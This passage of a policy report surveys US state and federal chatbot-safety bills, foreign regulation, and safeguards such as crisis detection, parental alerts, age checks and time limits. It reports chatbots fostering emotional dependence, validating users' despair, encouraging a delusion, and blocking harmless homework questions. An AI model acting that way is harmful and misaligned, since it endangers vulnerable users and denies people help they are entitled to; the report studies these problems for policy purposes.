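New York's approach has the advantage of clearly defining what companies may not sell to children. A company can't defend a manipulative chatbot with a risk assessment, and parents don't have to find the right settings. Steyer called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". Its weakness is that the same prohibitions apply to romantic chatbots and friendly-sounding homework assistants.

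California's conditions leave more room for useful products and require companies to look for dangers that legislators didn't foresee. They are also expensive and complicated. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the June version of the bill too prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network said it would impose disproportionate costs on startups. Encode and Children Now supported the bill but wanted it to be stronger. The final version exempts smaller companies from audits, which addresses the complaint about startups, but a company's small size doesn't make its chatbot safer for children.

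Neither state's new law does much to protect adults. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model for legislators, would treat chatbots as products and protect users of every age. Covering all ages would fit the lawsuits better, since many concern adults, though limits on adults are harder to justify.

### General-purpose assistants and the companies' lobbying

Most state laws exempt systems whose main purpose isn't companionship, such as customer service bots, business software and virtual assistants, according to MultiState. These exemptions make sense for a program that can only answer questions about deliveries, but they are much harder to defend for an assistant like ChatGPT that will talk about anything. A better test is whether the product, whatever its maker calls it, can carry on a personal conversation.

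The companies have tried to influence where this line falls. In September 2026, NPR's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that Google was helping with the legislation while pushing for loopholes, and that technology companies wanted the rules to exempt some of their key products. Industry lobbying is common, and developers can tell legislators when a rule would be impossible to follow, but they also have an obvious interest in exempting their own products.

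Similar wording in several states has added to the suspicion. Transformer found that bills in six states all relied on the attorney general for enforcement and carefully limited when rules for children applied. But Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objected to the limits, though for different reasons from the safety advocates. By contrast, The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, praised New York's S 9051 because legislators, the attorney general and children's advocates had written it, "not the industry it regulates".

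### Who should be able to sue

The states also differ on whether injured people can sue under the law, which is called a private right of action. California, Oregon and Washington allow such suits, but New York's S 9051 leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Families want to be able to act when officials don't, and one critic told Transformer that attorneys general frequently have to ask for money. Without this right, families can still bring negligence and product liability claims like those against OpenAI.

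Companies worry about paying large sums for technical mistakes. Oregon sets damages at $1,000 per violation, so a company that failed to give one required notice to each of 20,000 users there would owe $20 million if all of them had valid claims. That could make companies more careful, but it could also encourage them to fill conversations with warnings that protect them in court more than they help users. Adam's Law in California reduces this risk by letting families recover actual damages without setting a fixed sum. It also gives lawyers less reason to take a case where the harm is real but hard to value.

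### Challenges in court

No company appears to have challenged a companion chatbot law in court as of early December 2026, but companies have sued over related laws. In early November, Meta, Google and TikTok sued to block California's AB 1709, which bans addictive social media features for under-16s, arguing that it violates the First Amendment (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). xAI has sued over a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

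A suit in New York could affect the chatbot rules more directly. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) describes a challenge by the trade group NetChoice to the SAFE for Kids Act, a social media law. The chatbot law, S 9051, uses that act's methods for checking ages. If a court blocked the rules for those methods, S 9051 would still require companies to use another reasonable method.

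FIRE compares chatbot laws with state social media laws, several of which courts have blocked on free speech grounds. The comparison is strongest for New York's ban on personal opinions and flattery, because it restricts what a chatbot can write. A requirement to give a suicidal user a crisis number should be easier to defend, because it only adds brief factual information to the conversation. Both new laws include a clause meant to keep the rest in force if a court strikes down one part. Congress could still override them with a federal law.

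## What are Congress and other countries doing?

Congress could override the state laws, but it hasn't passed a chatbot law. By early December 2026 the House had approved a children's online safety package and Senate committees had approved several bills, but the two chambers appear not to have agreed on any of them. Other governments have relied less on the courts and more on regulators.

### The GUARD Act

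Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, six weeks after three parents testified to the Senate. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, despite what Hawley, in Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, called a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". His office's statement, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), said the families watching included parents whose children had died or harmed themselves "at the direction of AI chatbots", though no court has made such a finding.

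The committee also rewrote the bill. U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act* (2026) prints both versions.

| | Introduced, October 2025 | Approved by the committee, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Users of almost any chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Crime concerning suicide and self-harm | Offering a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" either, whatever the user's age | Offering a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to do either |
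| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Under both versions, companies could not offer AI companions to anyone under 18. Users could prove they are adults with, for example, an identity document or a bank or phone account based on one. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until the holders proved they are adults.

The bill's reach depends on whether a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT counts as an AI companion. The definition covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also does one of three things: expresses lasting affection, engages with a user's "emotional disclosures", or keeps up a persona while presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. A chatbot that comforts a 15-year-old after a breakup arguably fits, but one that explains fractions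 does not. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reported that critics feared the bill could keep children from using chatbots for homework or customer service. The rewritten definition partly addresses that objection, but a cautious company might still block minors altogether or stop its chatbot from discussing feelings with them.

State companion laws generally require a crisis protocol, but the GUARD Act does not, and it does less for suicidal adults than California's SB 243 already does. For adults, the act mainly requires notices that the chatbot is not human, does not provide medical or psychological services and is no substitute for a licensed professional.

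The criminal offence would also be hard to prove. Prosecutors would have to show that a company knew or recklessly disregarded the fact that its chatbot was soliciting, inducing or coercing minors to harm themselves. In recent tests, leading chatbots almost never encouraged suicide, so they would probably need internal records showing that the company had ignored a specific problem. Many of the families' allegations, such as the claim that a chatbot validated a user's despair, might not amount to soliciting or inducing. The original wording would have been easier to apply to these allegations.

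The US attorney general would enforce the bill's rules on age checks, disclosure and companions. State attorneys general could seek court orders but not penalties, and the bill would not give families a new right to sue. State laws at least as protective as the bill would remain in force.

The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since May, but the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it. Duball reported that House members had introduced a companion bill. If neither chamber acts before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

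### The House and Senate packages

On 29 June 2026 the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that House leaders used a fast-track procedure, which requires a two-thirds majority. The bill received 11 more votes than the 256 it needed.

The KIDS Act mostly concerns social media and other online platforms, which would need "reasonable policies" to address harms such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales. The bill would also require parental controls for AI chatbots.

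Until a late change, the bill required controls over design features that "result in" compulsive use, but the version the House passed covers features that "encourage" it. The new wording is easier to enforce because researchers have found it hard to show what any one feature causes.

The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously advanced four bills on 5 August. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the bills cover addictive design and AI chatbots, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless". *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that AI companies would have to add privacy safeguards and offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's chatbot use.

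The best-known Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), would impose a duty of care. Platforms would have to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors, not just have policies about them. For example, a platform might follow a sensible written policy on eating disorders but ignore its own research showing that its recommendations still lead teenagers to harmful posts. It might satisfy the House's standard but could be liable under the Senate's.

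Supporters of the duty of care think the House bill would make things worse. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, told a briefing reported by Roll Call that it would shield companies that families are suing. This is plausible, because a company could cite compliance with a federal standard as evidence that it had been careful. Opponents of KOSA say a duty of care would let the government restrict lawful speech. The Senate passed a similar bill by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but it never became law. This June, Blumenthal called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

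This dispute has little to do with chatbots. MediaPost's *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills* (2026) describes KOSA's duty as one for social media platforms. Both chambers want parental controls for chatbots, so a disagreement about social media could delay rules they broadly agree on. But those controls would do nothing for adults and little for children whose parents never set them up.

Other senators have proposed bills specifically about chatbots. In June, John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would set federal rules for chatbot providers on child safety, privacy and parental control. Curtis named "unhealthy emotional dependence" as one of the dangers (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). The bill is closer to California's conditions than to the GUARD Act's ban.

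Two more proposals followed in late July. One would bar features designed to make minors emotionally dependent, according to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported that the other would prohibit chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves or engaging in romantic interactions with them. The number of bills shows that regulating chatbots is popular in Congress, but it doesn't mean any of them is close to becoming law.

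### Preemption and the White House

Members of Congress also disagree about whether a federal law should replace state laws or add to them. The GUARD Act and the KIDS Act would both set minimum requirements and let states go further. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the House compromise, called the KIDS Act "a floor, not the ceiling".

President Trump has pushed in the other direction, signing an order against state AI laws in December 2025. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described it as hitting California hardest. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but this one told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and White House advisers to draft a federal law to override them. It said the draft should leave child safety laws alone. By June 2026 states had increased their regulation of AI, according to ABC News'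 *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The White House then offered Congress a trade, according to Axios reporting cited in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). It would accept KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital imitations of people, if Congress blocked state AI regulation for three years. Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's lead Republican sponsor, was working on the text.

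In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year block on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the block would apply to laws on AI development. That might include a duty to test a model before release, but not a rule about what a finished chatbot may say to a child. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies.

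The main argument for preemption is that companies can't easily follow dozens of different laws. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) warns that the nearly 100 state bills could create a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children. The burden is real, particularly for small companies, but many of the enacted laws are similar enough for a company to follow the strictest one everywhere. For instance, a company that reminds every user hourly that its chatbot is AI would also comply with a state law that requires a reminder every three hours.

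If Congress preempted state laws and exempted only their child safety provisions, adults in New York and California could lose the crisis protocols that now cover them. The GUARD Act would not restore those protocols.

The November 2026 elections may have changed the terms of any deal. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith expects state laws to keep differing, though a federal standard is possible. President Trump can still veto bills, so a law that leaves states entirely free to regulate may be as hard to enact as one that blocks state laws.

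### Rules outside the United States

The main foreign rules differ in whether they target dependence, harmful content, manipulation or the misuse of personal data.

| | In force | Proposed | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Rules on human-like AI, apparently since July 2026 | – | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies |
| Australia | Codes on harmful content and age assurance, since March 2026 | A general duty of care for online services | eSafety Commissioner |
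| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act, which covers some chatbots | Illegal-content duties for all chatbots | Ofcom |
| European Union | AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation, since February 2025; its duty to disclose AI, since August 2026 | Digital Fairness Act | Mainly national authorities |
| Italy | EU data protection law | – | Italian data protection authority |

### China

China has gone furthest in regulating emotional dependence itself. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with users. The final version may differ in detail. The draft would bar companies from designing such AI to replace users' social lives, control them psychologically or make them addicted. Companies would have to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are, intervene when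 either became extreme, and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Children would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services.

If a user explicitly said they intended to die by suicide or harm themselves, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This is close to what several American families say should have happened, but it would take many people. Suppose a service had 100 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the share OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. If each case took half an hour, the weekly work would be:

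100,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.5 hours = 75,000 hours

That is about 2,000 full-time staff, not counting the staff needed to handle false alarms. The rule also requires companies to monitor their users' emotions closely, in a country where the same regulator censors the internet. Some users might hide suicidal thoughts if they expected the company to call their family.

### Australia and the United Kingdom

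Australia's industry codes require companies to keep companion chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors or giving them content that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Services that present these risks must use age assurance. Industry groups wrote the codes, but the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered them and can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million in court. In October 2025 the commissioner ordered four companion chatbot companies, including Character.AI and Chai, to explain how they protected children.

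A rule that lists harmful subjects is easier to enforce than a rule on dependence, because the regulator can test a chatbot and read its replies. But a chatbot could follow the first rule and still encourage dependence, for example by telling a lonely 14-year-old every night that nobody else understands her.

The United Kingdom is trying to extend a law written for social media. The Online Safety Act of 2023 covers chatbots if they search the web or let users share content with each other, so it probably applies to Character.AI's user-made characters. It doesn't cover chatbots that only talk privately with one person and don't search the web. In February 2026 the government said it would apply the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

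Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so content that does so can be illegal under the act. But the crime depends on a person's intention, and a language model has none in the legal sense. The extension will work better if the law makes clear whose state of mind counts when a chatbot writes the content. Illegal-content duties would also do little about users' attachment to chatbots, because it is legal for a chatbot to encourage it.

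### The European Union and Italy

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a companion chatbot that pressures a depressed teenager to cut off friends. A company could argue that its chatbot's flattery emerged from training and that nobody intended to manipulate users. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but a regulator would first have to show that the system met every condition of the ban.

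The European Union's planned Digital Fairness Act may be better suited to addressing chatbot dependence. The European Commission has said it will tackle manipulative and addictive design under consumer law, and had planned to propose the act in late 2026. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a nonbinding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent.

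Italy has used an older data protection law against the chatbot Replika. Its data protection authority restricted Replika in 2023 and, in April 2025, fined the developer, Luka, €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis, informing users poorly and failing to check their ages. The authority didn't have to prove that Replika had made anyone dependent, so the fine is not evidence that it had. A company could also correct all these faults without changing how its chatbot treats lonely adults.

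### Lawsuits or duties in advance

Some U.S. states also impose duties in advance, but the United States relies more than these countries on lawsuits after someone has been harmed. Lawsuits are slow, and some, like Megan Garcia's, end in a settlement without a final ruling. A regulator can act before anyone dies and can require a safeguard without proving that its absence caused a particular death.

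Regulating early also means relying on weaker evidence. Nobody yet knows whether a two-hour reminder or a ban on romantic talk prevents any suicides, and a regulator's mistaken rule applies to everyone. A court examines one person's conversations in detail and can consider a harm that no legislator listed, such as a delusion about mathematics. Lawsuits also make evidence public, as the families' complaints did with the chat logs, whereas a regulator may keep a company's answers confidential.

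The two approaches can work together, as they do in the European Union's new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A family suing in Europe should therefore find it easier to counter the argument that ChatGPT is only a service. The directive covers death and medically recognised psychological harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm, but only if the family shows that this is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption, for instance with the person's medical history or the full chat record.

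## Which safeguards have been tried, and do they work?

Chatbot companies already offer most of the safeguards that families and legislators have asked for, at least to some users. Independent testers have found several of them unreliable, and little published research shows whether the safeguards protect people in danger. For some safeguards, the best evidence comes from crisis lines, social media or video games.

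### Crisis detection and hotline referral

Crisis detection starts with software that scans conversations for signs of danger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists among the company's tools. When ChatGPT detects that a user may be suicidal, it shows a local crisis line. Anthropic's Claude app shows a banner with similar information.

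Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms, because few users are suicidal in any given week. Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, show signs of planning suicide, the share OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. A detector that catches 95% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would raise 9,985 false alarms alongside 1,425 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
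|---|---|---|---|
| Show signs of planning | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Do not | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 alerts, about one in eight, are right. If engineers cut the share of users wrongly flagged to 0.1%, about 59% of alerts would be right. These error rates are assumptions, not measurements of any company's detector.

The example also shows why a single accuracy figure means little. According to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*, a lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's technology detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. A detector that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.85% of the people in the table while missing everyone in danger.

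How much a false alarm matters depends on what the company does next. A phone number on the screen costs an untroubled user a few seconds, so a company can afford to show it to 10,000 people who don't need it. A message to someone's mother or a police officer at the door can do real harm if the alert is wrong, so a person should check it first. Checking every alert would take a great deal of work. At five minutes each, a service with 1.2 billion weekly users would need:

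11,410 × 1,200 × 5 minutes ≈ 1.14 million hours a week

That is about 28,500 full-time reviewers. A company can avoid most of this work by reviewing only the most serious alerts, but then it will miss more people.

Research on crisis lines suggests that a referral may help. In 2007 Madelyn Gould and colleagues reported that suicidal callers to US crisis lines became less intent on dying during the call and less hopeless over the following weeks. The study had no comparison group, and everyone in it had already decided to call, so it doesn't show whether a banner would persuade someone to do so.

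Clinicians warn that a chatbot can leave someone in crisis more alone if it gives a referral instead of continuing the conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that it would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with under-18s, even in creative writing. This makes it harder to get dangerous information by asking for a story, but a story may also be a teenager's first attempt to raise the subject. A chatbot could decline to write the story and still ask how the writer is feeling.

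In August 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, but instructed them not to do so if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

An alert brings in another person even if the user never calls a crisis line. It could reach people like the 63% of young Americans who took advice from chatbots and told nobody about it.

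OpenAI lets parents link their ChatGPT accounts to their teenagers' accounts. Its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that trained reviewers check a serious concern about self-harm before the company notifies the parent. The notification briefly describes the concern but includes none of the conversation. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though OpenAI then tells the parent.

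Adults have had a similar option since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests how to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message, and OpenAI tries to finish each review in under an hour.

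This resembles part of a safety plan, in which patients prepare for the next crisis by listing warning signs, ways to cope and people to contact. In a 2018 study by Barbara Stanley and colleagues, US emergency patients who made such a plan and received follow-up calls had 45% fewer suicidal behaviours over six months than those who got usual care. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and a clinician helped to write each plan, so the result offers only indirect support for ChatGPT's version.

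Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, praised the idea of choosing a trusted person in advance. His organisation had helped OpenAI develop the feature. The main weakness is that people have to sign up, and someone who has hidden suicidal thoughts from everyone they know may be the least likely to name a contact.

Testers have repeatedly found problems with the parental alerts. Common Sense Media (2025) reported in October that alerts about suicide or self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours late. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) chatted with ChatGPT from a child's account and checked the linked parent's inbox for alerts. Conversations about physical harm triggered alerts only some of the time, though the researchers did not report results for suicide separately. Conversations about fraud,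 hate speech, malware and privacy triggered none, but OpenAI doesn't promise alerts on those subjects. ChatGPT also blocked harmless questions, including some about anatomy for homework, without telling the parent.

The most worrying result comes from the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, for which the Youth AI Safety Institute, a unit of Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the product's launch. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts.

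OpenAI warns that alerts may not start until a few hours after parents link an account. This delay could explain the result if the testers began at once. The reviewers may also have found the scripted messages unconvincing. But a parent who links the accounts after a frightening evening would face the same delay. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that his team was advising teenagers not to use the product.

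Even a reliable alert reaches only parents who have linked their accounts. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that fewer than one in ten teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision by the end of 2022. If suicidal teenagers on ChatGPT had linked accounts at a similar rate, the parents of more than nine in ten would receive no alert.

Parents and experts also disagree about when to send an alert. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), experts would notify parents of explicit self-harm or suicidal thoughts, but not of ordinary sadness or loneliness. Parents also wanted to know about sex, drugs, bullying and troubling role-play. The experts' narrower rule seems wiser, because teenagers who expect their parents to hear about everything may confide in another app or in nobody.

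OpenAI has said that when a teenager may be suicidal, it would rather alert a parent unnecessarily than stay silent. That is reasonable if the parent responds with concern, but less so if the teenager is distressed about a violent parent.

### When should a company call the police?

OpenAI distinguishes between users who may harm themselves and users who may harm others.

| Whom OpenAI may notify | Which users | Main reasons |
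|---|---|---|
| A linked parent | Teenagers | Serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating; an account closed over violence |
| A trusted contact | Adults who have named one | Serious concern about self-harm |
| Police | Anyone | Imminent and credible risk to other people |

In August 2025 OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. The next month it said that it would contact the authorities if a user under 18 was thinking about suicide, harm was imminent and the company couldn't reach the parents. The company's late-2026 guide to parental controls does not mention this step and tells parents to contact emergency services themselves.

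Some families, such as Joshua Enneking's, think a company should do more when it knows that someone is about to die. Sending help could save that person's life, which matters more than their privacy.

A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. About a fifth of the people US police have shot dead since 2015 had a known mental illness, according to a *Washington Post* database. Fear of a visit may also stop people from mentioning suicide. Counsellors at 988, who can talk to the person and judge the danger, say they involve emergency services in fewer than 2% of contacts. A chatbot company has less information than a counsellor, so there is a case for involving the police even more rarely, or for sending a mental health team where one exists.

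Facebook's use of software to find suicidal users' posts is a precedent, but it provides little evidence of whether such safeguards work. The company expanded this use in 2017, and a year later said it had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people. It appears not to have published how many of them were in real danger or what happened to them afterwards.

OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement over violence show how hard it is to judge such a system from outside. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many referrals led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters. In one case, a Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody, accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. ChatGPT's replies are essential evidence if a chatbot can encourage a delusion, but the farmer's lawyer,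 who denies that he is guilty, argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed.

Companies face criticism whether they report users or not. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes users' anger in 2025 when they learned that OpenAI scanned their chats and could report threats. In April 2026, Futurism reported that Sam Altman had apologized to the people of Tumbler Ridge for not telling the police about an account that OpenAI had banned before the school shooting there.

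Civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) have long argued that surveillance discourages people from speaking freely and seeking information. That objection is especially strong for chatbots, because people discuss their health and marriages with them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 146 government requests for users' content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

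OpenAI says that trained staff review flagged conversations in context and that it refers only imminent and credible threats to police. From early 2027, it will publish a safety report every six months. The reports would be more useful if they included data on false alarms, but OpenAI has left itself free to choose which data to publish.

### Age checks and teenage versions

Separate rules for teenagers depend on age assurance, which means verifying or estimating a user's age. Asking for a date of birth doesn't work well. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Ofcom found 32% of British children aged 8 to 17 had a social media account with an adult age. That figure is for social media, but children can give a chatbot a false age just as easily.

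OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates age from signs such as the topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had an account. If the system predicts that a user may be under 18, it moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens. An adult can reverse this by giving a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the picture.

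ChatGPT's age-detection system misclassifies both adults and teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teenage version and resented having to prove their age. If the system misjudged 1% of a billion adults, 10 million would be stuck there. Teenagers it mistakes for adults lose the extra protections, usually without a parent knowing.

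The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes mandatory age verification because it threatens anonymity and creates records that criminals can steal. In October 2025, for example, the messaging service Discord said that hackers might have obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 users from a company that handled its customer support. Deleting documents within a week limits the damage from a theft but doesn't prevent one.

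Mandatory age checks also raise a free speech problem. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites, despite objections from the ACLU and others. But that ruling concerned sexual material that states may keep from children. A law that made adults show identification before discussing grief or politics with a chatbot would be harder to defend.

OpenAI's approach partly avoids these objections, since most adults never have to show a document and those who are asked but refuse can still use the teenage version. But it requires the company to analyse how everyone uses ChatGPT. OpenAI has called asking adults for identification a "privacy compromise" but considers it worthwhile.

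ChatGPT for Teens reliably refused explicit sexual role-play in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, but some other protections had got worse since the launch. Maxwell (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens' Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement* that the chatbot still encouraged children to keep talking and behaved like a friend who was always available. Trials with adults have linked a friendly manner to attachment, so removing sexual content but keeping the friendliness may do little to reduce dependence.

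Other companies' safeguards are harder to assess. After a critical test in November 2025, Google told Futurism that it had specific policies and safeguards for minors. Meta said that the test predated important updates, and that it trained its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders inappropriately with teenagers. Neither statement included results. Briefly's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens* noted that Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s to use Claude, so it offers no teenage accounts or parental controls.

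Teenagers can also evade the controls. Experts told Consumer Reports that a child could open a new ChatGPT account with a different email address, or use ChatGPT without logging in. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) concludes that parental controls on the device are harder to get around, partly because they can block VPN apps, which hide a user's location. Device controls give strong protection only if parents set them up correctly.

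### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Many state laws require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to AI. The reminders are meant to make users less attached, but many attached users already know they are talking to AI. Character.AI displayed a message above its chats saying that everything its characters said was made up, and the *New York Times* reported that Sewell Setzer knew the character he was talking to wasn't real.

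In February 2026 Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot could even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their paper. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, so a reminder might encourage them to confide more and become more attached. WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, also reported their point that these disclosures lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

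They also worry that isolated people may feel lonelier when told that their only source of support isn't a person. They suggest that, in the most extreme case, someone might want to die to join the chatbot, and point to the final message of a young person who died by suicide.

The argument is plausible, but it comes from an opinion paper, not a trial. One person's message can't show that a reminder would have made a difference, and no published experiment appears to have tested how reminders affect lonely or suicidal users.

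Reminders that a chatbot is not human may still help a young child, or an adult who is only starting to wonder whether it is conscious. They are less likely to help someone who already has a firm delusion. Honesty is also an argument for reminders, since people have a right to know what they are talking to, whether or not it changes how they feel.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't oppose all reminders, but they want researchers to find out when to send them and when to pause them. A notice at the start of a conversation would probably do less harm than one that interrupts a user who has just described being completely alone. Laws that require a reminder every hour or every three hours apply regardless of what the user is saying.

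### Time limits and breaks

Time limits seem an obvious answer to dependence, and companies already use several kinds. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after long use. Parents can set quiet hours when their teenager can't use it, but the feature is off by default. Study hours, another option, start new chats in a mode designed for learning but don't block access.

A suggestion to take a break is easy to ignore, especially if the chatbot is also inviting another message. In its 2025 test, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT often ended replies with an offer to do more and that its conversations had no natural stopping point. Removing those offers might reduce use more than adding a reminder would.

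Research on gambling suggests that the wording of a reminder matters. In 2010 Sally Monaghan and Alex Blaszczynski compared messages on gambling machines and found that those asking players to reflect on their own behaviour had more effect on players' reported thoughts and behaviour than those that only gave information. A chatbot message such as "You have been here for three hours; is there someone you would like to call?" might therefore work better than a statement that the user is talking to AI. However, the finding may not carry over from gambling to chatbots, and the study relied on players' own accounts.

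Compulsory limits have a discouraging precedent in video games. In 2019 a Chinese law limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days, with penalties for companies that broke it. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had fallen. They couldn't separate children from adults in the data, so they may have missed an effect on children.

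Time may also be the wrong thing to limit, since a limit could reduce hours of use without easing the unhappiness behind them. When researchers paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI, those who had used it most each day did not benefit more than the others. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* cites a study in which stressful events and personal vulnerability predicted teenagers' overuse better than parental supervision did.

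A strict time limit creates the same problem for a suicidal user as an abrupt refusal. A 15-year-old who mentions wanting to die in the last minute of a daily allowance should not be locked out. Companies can solve this by keeping the conversation open long enough to connect the user with human help. Some teenagers might learn to mention suicide to get more time, but that is a much smaller risk than cutting off one who means it.

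### Bans for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI went beyond usage limits by announcing that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would cap their chats at two hours a day and gradually lower the cap (Fortune, 2025). It also introduced new age checks. Teenagers can still use other features, such as "Stories".

Bans have the great advantage of not depending on software to recognise a crisis. A teenager who can't chat with a character can't become attached to it or tell it about a suicide plan. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised Character.AI's age limit, but others doubted that the company could identify its young users. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users could easily enter a false age, though its undated guide may predate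 the new checks.

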